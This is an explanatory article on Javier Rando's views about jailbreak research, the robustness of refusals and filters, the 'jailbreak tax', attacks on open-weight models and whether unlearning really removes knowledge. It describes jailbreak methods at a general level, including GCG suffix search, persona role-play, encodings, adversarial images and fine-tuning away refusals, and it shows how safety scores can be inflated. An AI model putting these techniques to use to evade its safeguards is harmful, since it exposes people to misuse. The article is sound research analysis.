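# Javier Rando on jailbreaks, adversarial robustness and AI safety

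## Why jailbreaks matter more as models become more capable

Javier Rando is a safety researcher at Anthropic and did doctoral work on AI security at ETH Zurich. Rando thinks that most new papers on jailbreaks add little, but that jailbreaks become a more serious problem as models improve.

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to produce new text. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce content its safeguards should block, such as working instructions for a weapon. A safeguard is any measure against harmful use, such as training the model to refuse or filtering what users type and what the model writes.

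### What refusal training leaves in place

Developers first pre-train these models to predict text from much of the internet, which also teaches them about virology and software exploitation. They then turn the models into assistants by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on new data. Some of that data shows an assistant declining dangerous requests. These examples teach the models to refuse requests that look harmful, but don't remove what the models learned about virology.

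A model can refuse questions it is able to answer. To show this on a harmless subject, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model (anyone can download and change its parameters), to refuse mathematics. It then refused 95.5% of a set of grade-school problems, nearly all of which it could solve before. After a second round of fine-tuning, on ordinary questions and answers, it gave solutions again.

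No attack could extract dangerous knowledge from a model that lacked it. Researchers have tried to remove such knowledge from trained models, which is called unlearning, but it is hard to tell whether they have succeeded. In the 2025 position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr point out that a model can fail to state a fact that is still in its parameters.

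So in practice a great deal depends on the refusals and filters, and their robustness can be measured in two ways. Average-case robustness is how rarely a system fails across typical attempts. Worst-case robustness is whether it holds against the strongest attack the threat model allows. A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. A filter that stops 999 of 1,000 typical attempts does well on average, but it has no worst-case robustness if the remaining input works every time and a determined person can find it.

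### The argument from misuse

A table in Rando's *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), an essay in the blog post series of the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares what we have, what we want and what we do. We have pre-trained models "that have, and can use, hazardous knowledge". We want safe models, which do no harm and don't help with harmful activities. What we do is add security features, which often amount to refusing harmful requests. Refusal puts a barrier in front of the pre-trained model without making the model itself safe, so anyone who gets past the barrier has access to the original model.

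A jailbroken model that can only restate an encyclopedia article is about as useful to an attacker as a search engine, but one that can break into a hospital's network is as useful as a skilled accomplice. Even if the two models are equally hard to jailbreak, a failure rate that was tolerable for the weaker one may be intolerable for the stronger one, because each successful attack can do more harm. Rando and his three co-authors draw this conclusion in a single sentence of the position paper, writing that as the stakes rise with more capable models, "the risks of rare yet successful attacks become significant". Rather than derive it, they cite Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards a model needs to the dangers it poses.

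A made-up example shows how little comfort there is in rarity. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, and suppose the attempts are independent. It survives 1,000 of them with probability 0.999^1000, about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

At 3,000 attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 95%. To keep it to 1% over the original 1,000 attempts, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000. These numbers don't matter if a failure only produces a rude poem, but a 1% chance of a working attack on a power grid is already bad.

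(Independence is the unrealistic part. An attacker who watches which attempts fail will change the next one, and a jailbreak that has worked once can often be copied, both of which make things worse than the formula suggests. Against that, a developer who monitors accounts may ban the attacker long before the thousandth try.)

While still a doctoral student, Rando made a related point about testing in a statement on Rando's profile page at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Rando writes that evaluators should look for worst-case behaviours "adaptively", meaning with attacks designed around the particular defence, because those behaviours may have the largest impact. The stakes of evaluating safety measures properly "will only increase" as capabilities advance. Besides misuse, Rando writes about the difficulty of controlling systems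 more intelligent than people, and about societies that gradually disempower themselves by relying too heavily on AI.

These statements are all brief, and none cites a disaster caused by a jailbreak. In early 2025 the documented harm was slight, and the argument relied on a forecast that models would soon be able to do things that are dangerous if misused.

### Mythos Preview as a test of the premise

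Anthropic acted on that forecast on April 7, 2026, when it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It gave access to a group of large technology firms and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix their own flaws first. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

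Anthropic gave the "large increase in capabilities" as its reason for holding the model back. What would have to change before a release was the safeguards. In Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated June 2, the company wrote that general access would need highly robust protection against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. That is the misuse argument in corporate form: the capability had outgrown the barrier, so the company limited who could stand in front of it. (These are Anthropic's statements and not Rando's.)

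Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, so the claim deserves some suspicion. By May, security professionals were taking a more measured view, and some thought the wider reaction was overblown, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). The most careful outside check is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June 11 review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The review separates finding a flaw in software from building an exploit that takes advantage of it. An attacker needs both skills, and the announcement had not distinguished them.

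The evidence on exploits is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

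The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free usage into the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited piece of code that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that the capabilities were more than hype, and that wide availability would probably force defenders to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

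That seems enough to support Rando's premise, at least in cybersecurity. The argument requires the capabilities that safeguards restrict to keep becoming more valuable, as exploit development plainly has, but it doesn't require every skill to improve sharply at once.

### Whether a jailbroken model is still a good one

The argument so far assumes that an attacker who gets past a model's safeguards has access to its full capabilities, which may not be true. The tricks that get a request past a safeguard may also make the answer worse.

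Nikolić and colleagues, who include Zhang and Tramèr from the position paper, set out to measure this. Grading real weapon instructions takes rare expertise (and harm is hard to define in any case), so they used questions with known answers in biology and mathematics and made models treat those as forbidden. They did this by instruction, by fine-tuning, or by rewording the problems so that they sounded sinister. Then they applied eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers. Their "jailbreak tax" is the share of accuracy that goes missing:

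tax = (accuracy of the original model − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy of the original model,

where the jailbroken accuracy counts only questions the model didn't refuse.

For some attacks, the tax was as high as 92%. A loss of about that size takes Llama 3.1 70B from solving 94% of grade-school problems to solving around 8%. The largest losses came from methods in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until it gets past the model's refusals. Other methods caused almost no loss, including one that fills the prompt with examples of compliance. An attack's success at getting past refusals didn't predict its tax. For most attacks, the tax stayed about as high when the researchers moved from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to one with 405 billion, which complicates the claim that capability makes jailbreaks worse.

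A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic got a different answer in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Rando gave feedback on drafts of the paper. They tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do), on five Claude models using five biology benchmarks. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its score on average, while the strongest, Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 also scored higher than an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on every benchmark. An attacker who waits for the next model therefore gets a more capable one that, on most of the benchmarks, also loses a smaller share of its score when jailbroken.

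Both results can be right. Nineteen of the 28 attacks disguise the text with a code, and the transcripts show that weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode the question. More capable models can decode it, so that part of the jailbreak tax disappears. The three Llama models, by contrast, differ in size within one generation, and an attack that garbles the question makes a large model perform worse too. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of phrasing each task and kept the best score, as a patient attacker would. That lowers the tax overall, but it can't explain why the tax falls from Haiku to Opus, because they did the same for every model.

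The more worrying result comes from a single attack, which searches automatically for text that fools the filters. On the three models that Anthropic protects with its deployed filters, Zhu and colleagues found that this attack evaded the filters on 92–100% of a set of harmful biology prompts, with a loss of capability below 5%. Most of the other jailbreaks in the study don't defeat those filters at all, so this result is a much better guide to what a real attacker would get than the average across all 28.

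Some of the tax survives. Losses were larger on the benchmark that demands the most reasoning (21.8% across all models) than on the one that mostly tests recall (12.0%). In an early trial on an agentic task, where the model works through many steps by itself, a subset of the jailbreaks cost a version of Opus 4.6 about 40% of its performance. Serious misuse probably looks more like that trial than like a multiple-choice exam. The study also covers one company's models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. Still, a discount that varies this much from attack to attack is a poor thing to build a safety case on. Zhu and colleagues say so, and so does Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, who went through both papers on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

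### What the attacker could get elsewhere

Even a perfect jailbroken answer does little harm if the same answer is available without a jailbreak. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks therefore starts with how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If it adds nothing, the scoring stops. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, when the flaw became public and no other tool could find it, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

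This adds a qualification to the misuse argument that Rando's short statements leave out. Greater capability makes a jailbreak more harmful only while the model is ahead of what attackers already have. Anthropic itself expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and Uren (2026) published *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* before the end of June. A jailbreak of any given model is therefore most dangerous early and matters less as other models catch up. But the newest model is always in that early period, so the concern shifts to each new frontier model.

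People already disagree about this point in real cases. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-access model built on the same underlying system as its restricted Mythos 5. On June 12 the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched them off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the cause to be a reported jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only minor, known flaws that other public models could find unaided. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the government's report at Anthropic's request and without pay, told The Atlantic that it showed "the model working as intended" for defence (quoted in Willison, 2026). The government's letter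 gave no specifics, so its side of the dispute is mostly missing. The controls ended on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and both models returned the next day.

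## Which jailbreak research Rando considers worth doing

Rando takes jailbreaks seriously, but *Do not write that jailbreak paper* advises researchers to avoid working on new ones by default, "unless they have a very good reason to". The advice follows from Rando's view that jailbreaks are meant to test a security feature, and that the field already has plenty of tests that expose the same fault.

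### New vulnerabilities and better attacks

Rando complains that jailbreaks have become "a new sort of ImageNet competition". ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that teams competed for years to classify with the fewest errors. Jailbreak researchers compete on attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets a model to answer. The comparison is imperfect because fewer errors on ImageNet meant a better classifier, while a higher attack success rate is useful only if defenders learn from it why the safeguard failed.

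The early papers showed that refusal training fails when users manipulate the input, sometimes just by telling the model never to refuse. A later method, GCG, automatically searches for a string of text to add to a request to get the model to comply. Strings that it found on one model often worked on others, which surprised people. Other researchers had one language model write jailbreaks for another. Rando considers these fundamentally new approaches, and thinks that academics have since mostly pursued slightly higher scores.

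Before starting a project, researchers should ask whether they will find a new vulnerability or only a better attack on a known one. Rando calls the latter "not very interesting academically" and points out that people still evaluate robustness with the original GCG rather than its marginally improved successors.

Rando holds up research on buffer overflows as a model of a healthier field. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more data into a stretch of memory than fits there, and the excess overwrites whatever lies next to it. If that includes the return address, which determines where the program will jump next, an attacker can take control. After "Smashing The Stack for Fun and Profit" explained the technique in 1996, researchers developed new kinds of attack and defence instead of publishing hundreds of academic papers that each showed another overflow. Return-into-libc attacks, for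 example, reuse code already in memory, so they still work when a system blocks code that the attacker supplies. One defence, the stack canary, is a secret value placed beside the return address, and the program halts if the value has changed. Address space layout randomisation moves code around so that the attacker doesn't know where to jump, and control-flow integrity blocks jumps that the program was never meant to make.

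The analogy is more useful for explaining which research to reward than for identifying it. Programmers know what causes a buffer overflow, so they can tell whether two attacks exploit the same flaw. Nobody has a comparable account of jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues admit in the joint position paper that there is "no clear universal standard" for which inputs count as novel. They give the easy example of asking a model to repeat a harmful text, which makes it output harmful text but reveals no meaningful vulnerability. It is much harder to tell whether a jailbreak in a rare language and one in a cipher exploit the same weakness.

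### What a jailbreak paper should do

In the version on ICLR Blogposts, Rando lists what a jailbreak paper at a main conference should do. It should break something that people claim is robust. That means a system whose developers trained it to resist jailbreaks, and requests that violate the policy they trained it to follow; otherwise the findings probably won't transfer. It should also leave known weaknesses alone. Everyone knows that role-play and encodings work, so a new fictional scenario or a new code adds nothing. (Latent-space interventions, which change a model's internal activations, are one of Rando's examples of something that really was new.)

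Rando also warns against a game of whack-a-mole in which a developer patches an attack and researchers then show that a small change defeats the patch. Researchers already know that patches leave the underlying vulnerability in place. Rando does encourage work on new threat models, which appear as products change. For example, some models now take images as well as text, and agents carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A new kind of product may come with no claim of robustness to refute, so Rando seems to consider work on new threat models worthwhile even when it doesn't refute such a claim.

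Rando's example of a good target for jailbreak research is Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful content. Its developers presented it as robust even to attacks it had not seen. Rando would consider an attack that systematically got past it worthwhile, because everyone building defences on the same idea would learn of a weakness in it. He does not consider it worthwhile to show that models Y are vulnerable to method X and that a variant X′ does 5% better on them, though he keeps seeing papers of this kind.

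Suppose X is a role-play attack that works on 60 of 100 requests, and X′ is a new scenario that works on 65. Defenders knew at 60 that role-play defeats the model, and they learn nothing more at 65. The improvement may not even be real. If each attack faced its own random sample of 100 requests, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.65 × 0.35/100) ≈ 0.068,

or nearly 7 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 5. Running both attacks on the same requests would usually shrink the error.

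Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two attacks with reported success rates of 82.2% and 88.0%. The two papers used different requests and different target models, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily show progress. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that success rates often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them about attacks or about the relative safety of systems.

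Rando also wants defences held to a high standard, and refers researchers to the lessons of computer vision. Researchers in that field proposed many defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. According to Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, later evaluations broke most of those defences, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defence came out. The lessons they describe include giving the attacker full knowledge of the defence, so that its apparent strength doesn't depend on secrecy, and checking that an attack does better with more computing power. If it doesn't, the attack may be faulty, and its failure is weak evidence that the defence works.

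Some people think the bar for defences is already too high. The personal blog post *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)* describes researchers who left defence work because reviewers accept an attack that succeeds once but fault a defence that stops 95% of attacks for missing the other 5%. Its author would rather see a defence that stops 60% of known attacks and explains why it fails on the rest than one that reports 95% on a narrow benchmark. The complaint is anecdotal but plausible. It doesn't really conflict with Rando's advice, since reviewers can insist on a severe test and still accept a defence that only partly passes it.

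### Academic attacks and real threats

A new attack can still be useless to a criminal. In *Jailbreaking*, a post on a KU Leuven blog, Van hamme argues that attackers choose the easiest method. Clever prompts need constant adjustment as developers respond, so it is easier to download an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has already removed, or to permanently remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

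Governments worry about jailbreaks that reliably give accurate help throughout a harmful process, over many exchanges. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK's AI Security Institute, the speaker concentrates on these and sets aside one-off toxic replies. The speaker's team works with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic to find such jailbreaks and then develop fixes.

Many published attacks would not get that far. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) tested attacks against models with filters on both the input and the output, and at least one filter could detect nearly every technique. Studies that attack a model without its filters may therefore overstate the practical danger. (A real product runs only the filters that its developer chose, so "at least one" is a generous standard.)

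Some unrealistic attacks are still worth studying. Rando and colleagues give two valid reasons for research on attacks and defences: exposing real security vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding. If the aim is to expose a vulnerability, the problem can be loosely defined as long as the potential harm is "clear and immediate". For example, showing that people can manipulate a model into producing harmful content is worthwhile even if nobody can quantify "harmful". If the aim is understanding, they recommend narrow, formal problems on which researchers can measure progress and compare methods. Their precedent is earlier research on image attacks that changed each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. Few real attackers keep to that limit, but it gave researchers a common problem to work on.

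They want researchers to state each paper's purpose so that readers can judge it accordingly. A messy attack found by hand on a commercial product that will soon change can be a valuable warning but poor science. Work on a toy problem, such as jailbreaks restricted to a prefix of fixed length, may be good science but a poor warning. When a paper states neither purpose, its authors can answer complaints about rigour by citing its practical relevance, and complaints about realism by citing its scientific value.

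*The Jailbreak Tax* is an example of the scientific route, since Nikolić and colleagues measured how much existing attacks reduce accuracy rather than proposing a new one.

### Rando's own attack papers

Rando has co-authored jailbreak papers of the kind these tests are meant to sort. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade-Montixi et al., 2023), which lists Rando last of six authors, describes a way to automate role-play jailbreaks. One language model writes prompts that steer another into a persona willing to comply with harmful requests. GPT-4 gave harmful answers 42.5% of the time with these personas, compared with 0.23% without them.

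This paper would struggle as a new submission, because improvements on role-play are Rando's most common example of what not to write. It had a better case in 2023. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse such requests, and Rando later counted the use of one model to attack another among the advances that deserve credit. The paper's automation, which made such attacks easy to produce in bulk, contributed more than its fictional personas.

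In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) looked for images that jailbreak a newer type of model, which turns text and pictures into a single sequence of tokens (the units a language model reads). That conversion blocks the usual method of improving an attack image step by step, so they replaced the conversion with a smooth approximation. Their images got Meta's Chameleon models to give harmful information for 72.5% of requests.

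This work easily qualifies as exploring a new threat model, and Rando gives fusion models as an example of one. It is less convincing as a warning about real attackers, because the method requires full access to the model's parameters, and Van hamme's argument implies that anyone with that access would just modify the model. Its contribution is mainly scientific, which the position paper allows.

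### The debate over incremental work

In the ICLR version of the essay, Rando answers some of the objections raised when it circulated before publication. One was that systems are already becoming more robust, which Rando accepts in practice but not for worst-case robustness. Colleagues also pointed out that impact is hard to judge in advance and that researchers tend to believe their own paper is the one worth writing. They suggested that reviewers share the job of judging impact. Rando calls this a great point but still thinks such essays encourage self-reflection, and advises people to consult colleagues and outside reviewers while they are still developing an idea.

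Others defended incremental work because it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. Van hamme similarly argues that today's attacks have modest real-world impact but train the experts whom more powerful systems will require. Rando largely agrees but would rather have those people work on problems where they can make more of a difference. Rando recommends an agenda by Usman Anwar and colleagues, including Rando, that lists hundreds of such problems. Rando's own record gives the case for incremental work a little support, since a role-play paper was among the early steps towards the later work.

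Measurements provide a better argument for incremental attacks. Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks and tested them all on ten models under the same conditions. Some well-known ones never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, including TAP and DeepInception, both from 2023. But a version of JAIL-CON, which Fang and colleagues class with the attacks that encode or mask a request, worked on it 94% of the time. An evaluator who took Rando's advice about encodings too literally might have missed it. Rando could fairly answer that an attack that effective exposes a new vulnerability, but somebody had to build and run it to find that out.

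*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) values attacks in a third way, by how much they improve a model's safety when developers use them as red-teaming material. This value was only weakly related to attack success rate, and the attacks that looked most valuable individually did not necessarily make the best set. The first finding supports Rando's objection to chasing higher scores, but the second means an unoriginal attack may be worth having if it covers a gap left by the others.

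### Whether the field changed course

Research has moved somewhat in the direction Rando wanted. Schwinn and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time as the position paper, and they cite it as reinforcing theirs. They also criticised the emphasis on record attack performance against proprietary models, and the 2026 work on comparing success rates continues that line. Attention has also moved towards agents, as a September survey suggests. The full title of *SoK* (2026) refers to rethinking jailbreaking "in the Era of Agentic AI". None of this shows that Rando's essay caused the change, and agents would have attracted researchers anyway.

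New variants have also kept appearing. The survey's references include *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, a refinement of GCG that appeared at a 2025 conference. Papers from early 2025 are weak evidence that anyone ignored Rando, since many were finished before his advice was available. But of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt, 11 rely on role-play or another invented context and 11 on encoding or masking, so nearly three quarters belong to broad families that were already familiar.

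Some critics of the current contest don't want to end it. Schwinn and colleagues call for community leaderboards with standard tests, and Fang and colleagues now run one where anyone can submit an attack. A 5% improvement often means little now, and a shared leaderboard would make it meaningful but also give people another reason to pursue it.

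## Why language models are harder to secure than image classifiers

A leaderboard only works if people agree on what counts as a successful attack. Researchers who attacked image classifiers agreed on that early, but progress on defences was still slow. In the position paper, Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. They warn that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress".

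### The image problem

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat or dog. Its loss is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct class. The attacker looks for a small change to the picture that makes the loss as large as possible. If x is the picture, y the correct class, f the classifier and δ the change, the attacker's problem is

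maximise loss(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every colour value i.

Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each one can move by at most 8 steps, which people barely notice.

Every part of this problem is precisely defined. The attack succeeds if the classifier gets the picture wrong, which a computer can check. The bound ensures that a picture of a cat still shows a cat. Without it, the attacker could swap in a photograph of a dog, and the classifier would be right to answer "dog". The attacker can calculate how each colour value affects the loss, change the values slightly to raise the loss, trim any change that exceeds the bound, and repeat. Automated attacks of this kind outperformed people.

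Researchers could also use a mathematical certificate, which proves that the worst case is no worse than some limit. Schwinn and colleagues explain that the true worst case lies between this limit and the worst result found by an attack. The gap between the two was often wide, and most certificates didn't scale to large datasets.

Even this well-defined problem remains largely unsolved. Solving it would also meet only a minimum requirement, since a classifier that resists changes of 8/255 may still fail against larger or different ones.

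### What jailbreaks lack

Researchers have no formula for measuring whether a language model's response is harmful. Early jailbreak researchers checked whether a response contained certain phrases, which is a poor guide to whether it would help anyone cause harm. Most now ask another language model to judge the response, a task that non-experts also struggle with.

Language models also have no natural bound on the input. An altered picture of a cat is interesting only because it is still close to the original. A jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to any original prompt, because bomb instructions are harmful whatever prompt produced them. The attacker can tell a story, hold a long conversation or paste in gibberish, and the defender has to guard against all of these.

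The attacker's search is also harder. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker cannot move a word slightly towards another word, as they can change a pixel by 8/255. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^20, or about 10^90, possible strings of 20 tokens. There is also no loss function for "harmful", so GCG and similar methods maximize a substitute, usually the probability that the response begins with a phrase such as "Sure, here is".

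That substitute can understate or overstate a model's robustness. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that a model can open with the agreeable phrase and then give a safe answer. A model that would naturally agree in different words, however, looks more robust than it is. The search also takes a lot of computation, since GCG with its default settings runs the target model 256,000 times for a single request.

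Weak attacks make it hard to know whether a defence works. Schwinn and colleagues describe a simple check from the image field. If the evaluator removes the bound on changes to the image, the attack should always succeed, so a failure means that something is wrong with the test. Attacks on language models often fail even though they have no such bound, so an evaluator can't tell whether a failure is due to a strong defence or a poor search.

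In early 2025, Rando and colleagues said that human experts found better attacks than automated methods did. That is less clear now, because an automated search reliably got past Anthropic's filters in the 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues. There is still no way to show that a search has found the worst case. Developers defend models by training them against known attacks or adding filters, but neither method gives a guarantee that anyone can calculate.

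### Scoring a defence

Using a language model to judge whether attacks succeed creates a loophole, which Rando and colleagues illustrate with a defence that contains the same judge. To use made-up numbers, suppose an attack produces 100 responses, 40 of them harmful, and the judge flags 30 of the 40. If a developer builds that judge into the product and blocks whatever it flags, those 30 responses disappear. When the evaluator runs the judge on the rest, it flags nothing, so the measured attack success rate is 0% even though ten harmful responses got through.

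If the judge gives the same verdict both times, the score would be perfect with any other numbers too, because the defence has already blocked every response that the judge would count against it. Using a filter that only resembles the judge also inflates the score, but by less.

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect safety score but is useless. In an image classifier, a similar failure would show up immediately as low accuracy on ordinary pictures. Language models do too many things for one test to cover, so evaluators have to decide which kinds of usefulness to measure. Beyer and colleagues want every defence paper to report, alongside its safety results, how often the model refuses harmless requests. One existing test set of such requests includes a question about how to stab a balloon to make it pop.

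They also found that the verdicts of two popular judges, compared on more than five million responses, differed by up to 25% for particular attacks. Small errors add up when an attack gets many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, an attack that makes 60 attempts has a 1 − 0.98^60 ≈ 70% chance of at least one false success. GCG's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B also ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable implementations of the same test, a much larger gap than the 5% improvements Rando complains about.

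Closed models are also harder to study because their developers update them without saying so. If an attack works in March and fails in June, the developer may have fixed the underlying weakness, trained the model to refuse that one attack, or put a filter in front of it. An outsider can't tell which, and can't go back to the March version to check. These patches protect users, as Rando and colleagues accept, but make it nearly impossible to measure progress. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies give researchers access to versions that don't change for a guaranteed period.

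### When the attacker can change the model

Open-weight models don't have this problem, since anyone can keep a copy and test it again. But for the same reason, the developer can't withdraw a dangerous model or monitor its users, and an attacker can change the model as well as the prompt. This is a practical concern, since the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers were using cheap open models.

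An attacker can benefit from fine-tuning a language model until it stops refusing, even if this damages the model's other abilities, as long as it still provides the harmful information. Fine-tuning an image classifier until it makes mistakes would be pointless, because the attacker would only break their own copy.

Some researchers therefore try to build "un-finetunable" models. No model is literally un-finetunable, because anyone who has the parameters can edit them. Rando and colleagues suggest testing whether the edits achieve anything useful, in particular whether an attacker can teach the model something new without making it worse at everything else. This is hard to measure. Evaluators also have to search over changes to the parameters, and there are often 1,000 times as many parameters as values in an input. A badly chosen setting can make a weak defence look strong.

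In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) turned this into a test for models that refuse harmful requests. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge exam. Without this limit, one attack made Qwen3-8B highly compliant but cut its exam accuracy from 59% to 18%. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, tuned each attack to each model, and scored the responses from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

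All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack. Five of them were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, including Circuit Breakers, the defence Rando named as a worthwhile target. A defence called TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model got only about 18% on the exam before any attack, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. In smaller experiments, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as easy to tamper with.

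### Why unlearning is hard to verify

Unlearning is more ambitious than refusal training, and it originally had a clear definition. After a developer removes one record, the model should be indistinguishable from one trained without it. With a small classifier, a researcher can check this by training the second model and comparing the two.

This doesn't work for a topic like biological weapons. The relevant facts are spread over an unknown number of documents, and they overlap with ordinary virology that the developer wants to keep. Retraining a large model without those documents can cost millions of dollars, so there is usually no such model to compare with. Evaluators ask the model questions instead, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

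In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues, with Rando as last author, tested whether unlearning really removes knowledge. They examined two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, on Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, alongside DPO, a standard method that they used to teach refusal. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The untreated model scored 64.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. They then tried to recover the knowledge in ways that could have taught the model little or nothing new.

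| Method | Accuracy after treatment | Accuracy after the best attack in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 29.9% | 64.7% |
| NPO (unlearning) | 29.5% | 47.4% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.3% |

All three methods appeared to work before they were attacked. The attacks showed that RMU, which Łucki and colleagues considered the strongest method of its time for unlearning hazardous knowledge, had hidden nearly all of that knowledge rather than removing it. RMU's developers had promised protection only against attackers limited to prompting the model, and these attackers had full access to it. But full access is the realistic assumption for an open-weight model. NPO withstood the attacks better, though the model also lost more of its general knowledge.

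### Filtering the training data

The obvious alternative is to filter the dangerous material out of the training data. This comes close to the original definition of unlearning, because the model has never seen the documents, except any the filter missed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They also trained an unfiltered model for comparison.

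The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could resist. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Adding Circuit Breakers helped with that, but no tested defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

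In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a run of ten thousand steps takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs around $50. That assumes the attacker has suitable training text and knows how to use it, which may be the larger obstacle. The team, which includes several researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, ran its own test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, then measured the cost of restoring the lost ability. The cost rose with model size but was still only about $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. They call the protection of open-weight models "an unsolved problem".

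To make dangerous knowledge harder to get from a model, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text so poorly that an unfiltered model could have matched it with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. With whole documents removed instead, the figure was only about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging.

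Filters depend on labels, which contain mistakes. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to confine unwanted knowledge to a small set of parameters during training and then delete those parameters. The method still works reasonably well when some of the unwanted text has no label. In their test on a small model, an attacker had to train the model on 92 million tokens to restore its knowledge of biology, the same as after strict filtering and seven times as many as after the unlearning method RMU.

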